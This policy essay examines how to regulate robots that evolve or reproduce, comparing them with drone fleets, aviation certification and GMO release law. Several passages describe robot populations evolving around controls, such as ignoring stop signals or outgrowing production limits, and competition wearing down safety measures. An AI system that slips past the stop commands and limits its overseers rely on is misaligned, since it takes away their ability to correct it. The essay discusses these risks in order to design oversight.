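A recorder does not stop a robot, however, and someone has to read the data. If 11,700 robots each work ten hours a day, they produce 117,000 hours of records daily. Software would have to search most of these records for problems that people had thought to define. The recorder would also be more effective if missing data had a consequence. For example, charging stations could withhold power from any robot that had not uploaded its records.

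The records also help determine who is responsible. Eiben and his co-authors borrow a test under which at least one person must understand how the system works and what its actions mean for others. They concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to fully meet this test. Until someone does, the operator should be legally responsible for all descendants of the robots it releases. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by arguing that evolution, not an employee, produced the harmful design.

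### Robots that adapt around the controls

Eiben and colleagues warn that any of these controls may stop working as the robots evolve. If a random change lets some robots reproduce despite a control, they leave more descendants and the change spreads, even if no robot understands the control or wants to avoid it. People would have to keep revising the controls, as they revise pest control when insects become resistant.

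Human sympathy may also weaken control over the robots. Owners might give extra power to robots with large eyes or pleasant sounds, or a supervisor might be reluctant to press the stop switch. Some people may come to see an evolving population as a form of life and object on moral grounds to ending it. Sympathy would be less likely to interfere with an automatic limit on production than with a switch that one person must decide to press, although people could still vote to raise the limit.

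In 2021, Eiben and his colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least partly on their own to appear within a decade. They argued that waiting until problems appear would probably be too late, in response to the objection that such concerns are far-fetched.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics about robots physically reproducing. The Cornell robots needed people to supply finished cubes, the British–Dutch project's hardware proved more restrictive than expected, and a person steered the Columbia robots. Strict rules written now for self-reproducing robots would mostly burden small laboratory projects and might not suit the technology that eventually emerges.

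The reply is much weaker for evolving controllers, because embodied evolution has run on physical robots since at least 1999, and a company could try it on machines it already owns without working out how robots could build other robots. A sensible rule would therefore apply in stages. Operators would need approval before letting controllers evolve around bystanders. Robots would have to be produced centrally once they could make working copies of themselves outside a laboratory from parts that people had not prepared for them.

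## Where comparisons between evolving robots and drones hold and fail

Drones already fly in large numbers but do not evolve, while robots that evolve have mostly stayed in laboratories. Detailed rules govern drones, and the literature on robot evolution covers machines that change after release. The table shows how far the work in each field applies to the other.

| Feature | Robots that evolve or reproduce | Drone fleets today | Does the comparison hold? |
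|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Robots lead to more robots, through a facility or by copying themselves | Factories build drones when customers order them | No |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive a parent's description, with changes | New models and software versions keep much of the old design | For designs |
| Variation | Random mutation and mixing | Engineers' changes, plus users' modifications | Partly |
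| Selection | A score, or survival, decides which descriptions continue | Buyers, companies, regulators and armies choose | Partly |
| Energy supply | People in experiments, but an escaped population would have to find its own | A battery that runs out within one flight | No |
| Lifetime | A family line can outlast all its members | Each drone wears out, but a design can last for years | For designs |
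| Identifiable owner | May become unclear after a few generations | Usually an operator, a buyer or an account holder | Rarely |
| Approved machine stays the same | No | The hardware mostly does, the software does not | For software |

### Why drones do not multiply

Nothing a drone does in flight produces another drone. The number in use depends on what people buy and what wears out:

*drones next year = drones this year − drones retired + drones bought*

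The number of working drones depends on how many people buy and how long each one lasts, so the formula for self-copying robots, which multiplies the population by *R* in every generation, does not apply. If customers buy 10,000 drones a year and each lasts four years, the number settles at 40,000, however many there were at the start. If customers stop buying, it falls to zero within four years. A hundred drones lost over a forest do not start a population there, because their batteries run out within the hour and they stay where they fell.

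A company that spends its earnings on new drones can make its fleet grow for a while as if the drones were reproducing. If each delivery drone earns enough in its lifetime to buy 1.1 new ones and the company spends all of it on drones, the fleet grows as if *R* were 1.1. The growth ends when the company runs out of customers or a manager decides to stop buying, so a city worried about it needs to forecast orders rather than use an epidemic model.

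Drone factories already resemble the central reproduction facility that Eiben and colleagues proposed for evolving robots, because the manufacturer can count its output, test each unit and stop production. The resemblance is weaker in wartime Ukraine, where volunteers have assembled small drones at home from parts bought online. Inspectors cannot visit thousands of homes, but they could more easily monitor the factories that make the circuit boards, because there are far fewer of them.

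American radio rules already act at that level. The FCC's ban on certain companies' "logic-bearing hardware" covers components that use digital techniques and generate more than 9,000 timing pulses a second, as Holland & Knight explain. It excludes housings, wiring and plain battery cells. The FCC's concern is national security, but its definition covers the parts that a home workshop is least able to make. A regulator could use a similar definition to limit the parts available to robots that build robots.

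### Designs that compete

The comparison with evolving robots holds better for drone designs than for individual drones. Both armies in Ukraine steer small attack drones by radio and jam each other's signals. In 2024 Russian forces began using drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture without radio. Ukrainian companies were developing their own versions within months. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, so the design spread only because jamming had become the bigger problem.

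Ukraine has an unusually explicit system for choosing between drone designs. Military units earn points for hits they confirm on video, and since 2025 they have been able to spend those points on drones in a government marketplace. Designs that do well at the front should therefore attract more orders.

These designs meet the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variants exist, some succeed more than others, and later generations inherit the differences. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that meeting these conditions shows very little, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Their subject is artificial intelligence, but they cite aircraft as a technology that develops partly by trial and error and partly through engineers' understanding of physics.

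Engineers decide which variations to try, and buyers decide which ones continue. The engineers who added optical fibre could draw on armies' decades of experience guiding missiles by wire, rather than waiting for a lucky mutation. They could also copy an enemy's design outright, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. People can also change a scoring system that rewards the wrong thing, as the Ukrainian government has done by revising the points for different targets.

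Boudry and Friederich say the second kind of choice matters more. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry wrote, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." Breeders have made many dogs gentle by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and have made fighting dogs vicious by doing the opposite.

That is only partly reassuring for drones, because an army prefers a drone that continues when its link is jammed, while police protecting a stadium would prefer one that lands. If wartime designs enter civilian markets, they will bring with them the resistance to jamming that was developed for war.

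### What human selectors miss

People can also choose badly because they see only how a machine behaves. *Evolvable AI*, by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open surroundings without that control. They consider the second far more dangerous. But their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that breeding can go wrong too, since tests of a complex system's outward behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures.

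Drone trials show how large this problem is. The first phase of BEYOND, an FAA trial programme that began in 2020, logged more than 70,000 flights, 48,000 of them beyond visual line of sight, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. Even if none had ended in a serious failure, the FAA could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate was below about one in 23,000 (3 ÷ 70,000). Wing's plan for Houston implies 30,000 deliveries a day, so a failure rate too low for the whole programme to rule out could still mean about one serious failure a day there. The flights also involved many aircraft and software versions, so they are weaker evidence about any one aircraft or version.

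Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for thousands of years without any knowledge of genetics. That is true, but a hidden defect in shared software can affect every drone in a fleet at once, whereas a dog with a hidden defect bites one person at a time.

### When software changes after approval

Amazon says it demonstrated its MK30 delivery drone to regulators with the full production hardware and software, and that safe flight in light rain was one of the main things it tested. It also says that no single failure in the drone's flight-critical systems can cause a loss of control. Amazon began deliveries with the MK30 in November 2024.

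The next month, two MK30s crashed four minutes apart on test flights. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), based on NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, traces the crashes to a software update that made the drones' lidar (laser distance sensors) more prone to errors in rain. False readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software cut power to the propellers while one drone was 217 feet (66 metres) up and the other 183 feet (56 metres).

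The previous model had a backup sensor that might have prevented the shutdown. Amazon called the reporting misleading and rejected the assumption that the old system would have prevented an accident, according to Futurism's *Droning On*. Either way, the update had undone a property that Amazon had specifically tested. The crashes happened on test flights, where a company should discover such a fault, but two drones failing the same way within minutes suggests that a fleet-wide release could have caused many more crashes.

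Aviation regulators have long dealt with products that change after approval. The FAA (2000) revised its certification rules because fewer products were completely new and more were repeated changes to older designs. It wanted significant changes to meet the latest safety standards as far as practicable. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, an FAA amendment in force since 2013, requires applicants to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects.

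That limit makes sense for a new cabin door, because an engineer can explain why the door won't affect the engines. It is harder to apply to software. When Amazon changed how its drones processed lidar readings, the change turned out to affect the motors. In a trained neural network, an adjustment that improves performance in rain may worsen it in dust, even if no engineer touched the part that handles dust. It is safest to assume that each update affects the whole system, so the maker should repeat the whole test set every time.

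European law has begun to address machines that learn. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions use "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Makers will have to consider how that behaviour could develop after sale and keep records of later versions of the safety software. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented in the first one, but they do for unplanned changes that affect compliance. Drones under EU aviation law mostly fall outside the act's direct duties, but an aviation authority could adopt the same approach.

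"Self-evolving" in these rules mostly means learning. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (2026) distinguishes evolution from learning by whether a process varies, selects and retains abilities across generations. A drone that adjusts its controller in the wind is learning, but a company that releases ten variants and copies the best one to the whole fleet is running a kind of evolution. An advance list of permitted changes works reasonably well for learning within known limits but badly for evolution, which is useful because it finds designs that nobody listed.

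### Drone rules applied to robots that all differ

Drone rules that cover machines by model would help least with evolving robots. Under eCFR's *Declaration of compliance*, the American rule for flights over people, an applicant declares that a small drone meets the requirements for Category 2 or 3. The declaration covers a make, a model and a range of serial numbers, so a test of a few units stands for all of them. An applicant could not make this declaration for robots that each have a different body, because they would not share a model.

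Testing every robot in a generation of 10,000 for two hours would take 20,000 hours. A regulator could instead test 300 robots chosen at random. If they all pass, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the generation is dangerous. But almost 100 dangerous robots may remain, and nobody would know which ones. The regulator would also need to test a new sample from the next generation.

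Eiben and colleagues suggest an earlier and cheaper check, in which software examines each new robot's description before anyone builds the robot and deletes descriptions that fail. This could reject a robot that is too heavy or has exposed blades, but it would be less reliable for judging behaviour, because that depends on a simulator with its own errors.

Recall by model fails for the same reason, but investigators could trace a fault through the robots' family tree as long as each robot has only one parent. If robots have two parents and pair at random, then in a population of 1,000, a robot whose line survives will be an ancestor of almost everyone within about 20 generations, and recalling its descendants would mean recalling almost the whole population. Investigators would then do better to search every robot's description for the faulty passage, much as doctors test patients for a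 gene.

Lineage records could help trace faults in ordinary drones now. Many manufacturers modify open-source flight software such as ArduPilot or PX4, so drones with different names and makers can inherit the same error. A recall by model would miss some of them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact AI agents keep lineage records of their software components and configurations. The same records for drones would show which products share faulty code.

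Operator liability carries over to evolving robots better than approval or recall, because it falls on whoever releases the machine, whatever its design. It is harder to apply when robots from different companies exchange controllers. If one company's robot injures someone while using a competitor's controller, the victim should be able to claim from the robot's company, which chose to accept outside controllers and can then claim against the competitor. Manufacturers' liability is also changing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps manufacturers responsible for defects in updates under their control and requires courts to consider a product's ability to continue learning.

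Of the rules used for drones, externally imposed limits on what a machine can do apply best to evolving robots. A maximum weight, a maximum speed, a boundary and a compulsory identity signal apply to 10,000 different robots as easily as to 10,000 identical ones. These measures cannot show that a robot behaves well, but they limit the damage if it does not.

### From identical swarms to mixed traffic

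Most laboratory swarms consist of identical robots that belong to one team and pursue one goal. But drones in real airspace will belong to competing companies, and they will share that airspace with other operations. The FAA says one of its main objectives is to separate routine drone flights from the operations already there.

The amount of testing shows how much this matters. With *k* software versions in the same airspace, the number of kinds of encounter between two drones is

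*k(k + 1)/2*

which includes meetings between drones running the same version. An identical swarm has one kind. Ten companies with three versions each have 30 versions and 465 kinds of encounter, and an update to one version means testing 30 of them again. A hundred robots that all differ have 4,950 possible pairs, none of which repeats another, so evolving robots would make the problem worse.

Competition also changes what the machines' owners want. Suppose two drones need the same crossing. If both yield, each loses 10 seconds while they sort out the order. If one pushes ahead, it loses nothing and the other loses 20 seconds. If both push, each loses 60 seconds to an emergency manoeuvre. When a share *p* of all drones push, the average delays are

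- for a pushing drone, 60*p* seconds
- for a yielding drone, 20*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 10*p* seconds.

Pushing is faster as long as fewer than a fifth of drones push, so a company that keeps whichever software delivers soonest will drift towards pushing, even if no engineer intends it. When a fifth of drones push, pushing and yielding drones both lose 12 seconds on average, more than if all had yielded, and 4 per cent of encounters end in an emergency manoeuvre. A single owner of all the drones would avoid this because it would bear the delays of both drones in each encounter.

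Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a larger version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects competition to weaken human safety measures until only the most competitive designs survive, whatever their makers would have preferred, but he accepts that coordination could prevent this. Aviation has a good chance of coordinating, because one authority can set a common rule on who yields and check flight records for drones that break it.

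Robots that run the same software will still fail together in traffic with other robots. But some laboratory findings, such as a group's ability to stay together and free itself from a broken member, depend on every robot following the same rule. Those findings need to be tested again among robots that follow different rules.

### Released organisms as a model

The law on genetically modified organisms may be a better starting point than drone law for governing machines that reproduce. The EU's Directive 2001/18 defines an organism as something "capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". If "design descriptions" replaced "genetic material", the definition would cover both robots that build copies of themselves and robots that only exchange controllers.

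The directive requires releases to proceed step by step, and an applicant may reduce containment and increase the scale only if the results of the previous step support it. The applicant must first assess the risks to health and the environment, then get consent for a field trial and separate consent to sell the organism. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years before renewal and comes with a monitoring plan. The company must report new information about risks, and authorities can then restrict or stop the release.

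Drone regulators take a similar but less structured approach. Under the FAA's "crawl-walk-run" method, small early operations provided data before larger ones began. The agency's BEYOND programme will double in size in its second phase. The main difference is that the directive makes permission for a larger step depend on the results of the smaller one. A drone regulator could add that condition to any permit.

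A Swiss case shows why monitoring has to extend beyond the approved site. Switzerland has a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, but in 2012 Nicola Schoenenberger and Luigi D'Andrea reported herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape growing beside Swiss railway lines, probably from seed spilled in transport. Railways controlled weeds with the herbicide these plants tolerate, which gave them an advantage over other plants. Robots that had evolved to ignore a stop signal would have the same advantage over other robots wherever people relied on that signal.

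Evolving robots would be easier to control than genetically modified plants in some ways and harder in others. They still need factory-made parts, whereas plants find light and water for themselves. A regulator can also require a robot to have a serial number, a recorder and a stop command, which is impossible with a seed. But under gene-technology law, applicants must provide evidence that the modification remains stable, which allows inspectors to identify a plant's descendants with one laboratory test. Evolving robots would keep changing, so consent for their release would have to cover a permitted range of designs and end when the population left that range.

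### Whether to regulate evolving robots now

Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation of evolvable AI, and much of their reasoning would apply to robots. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. A self-sustaining population of robots would be a good example of such harm, since a regulator that waits for proof may get it only after the robots have spread. Early rules would affect few people, because hardly anyone yet has a business that depends on these machines.

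Two technical developments strengthen their case. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* cites experiments that evolved the bodies and controllers of four-legged robots through physical trials. The robots could change shape mechanically, so researchers didn't have to build a new body for each design. Language models are also beginning to help with design. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to propose simulated robot bodies and stores what it learns in a library of skills. The paper recommends human engineering review and stress tests before anyone uses such designs in physical robots.

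The first argument for waiting is that much of the work on evolving robots still happens on computers. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) evolved controllers for small wheeled robots in simulation. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026), each generation produced 200 new robots, and the runs in which robots also learned lasted 166 generations, or about 33,000 simulated bodies per run. Building that many at a rate of one an hour, day and night, would take almost four years.

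Caution can also do harm. Boudry argues that the precautionary principle accounts for the dangers of a new technology but not for the benefits people lose without it. He blames it for avoidable deaths from fossil-fuel pollution where countries rejected nuclear power, and for blindness and stunted growth where they blocked Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A. Evolving robots do not yet offer comparable benefits, so these examples are a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against an early permit requirement. A broad rule could still stop useful work on robots for mines or damaged reactors, and whoever drafted it would be guessing which designs to cover.

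The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues propose controls on replication. The remaining task is to define when a system needs such controls. Rana and Singh suggest checking for five properties, and the next table applies their test to an ordinary delivery fleet.

| Property | Delivery drone fleet today |
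|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | No, people order drones and approve software releases |
| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, through software versions |
| Produces variants | Yes, engineers write or train them |
| Faces selection | Yes, through sales, delivery times and safety records |
| Acts on its surroundings | Yes |

A fleet that cannot reproduce still has four of the five properties, so counting them would include almost every product that receives updates. Rana and Singh more usefully ask whether the properties form a working evolutionary loop. In a delivery fleet, a person completes the loop by approving each release. If the company let its software create variants overnight, score them on the day's deliveries and install the best one on every drone, the loop would run without that person, even if the number of drones stayed the same.

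Regulators could write that threshold into drone permits now. An operator would need a named person to approve each new version before it flew near bystanders, and would need a separate permit to remove that step. This would not restrict simulations or closed laboratories, and it would burden today's operators very little. Detailed standards for evolved bodies can wait until someone has built enough of them to test.
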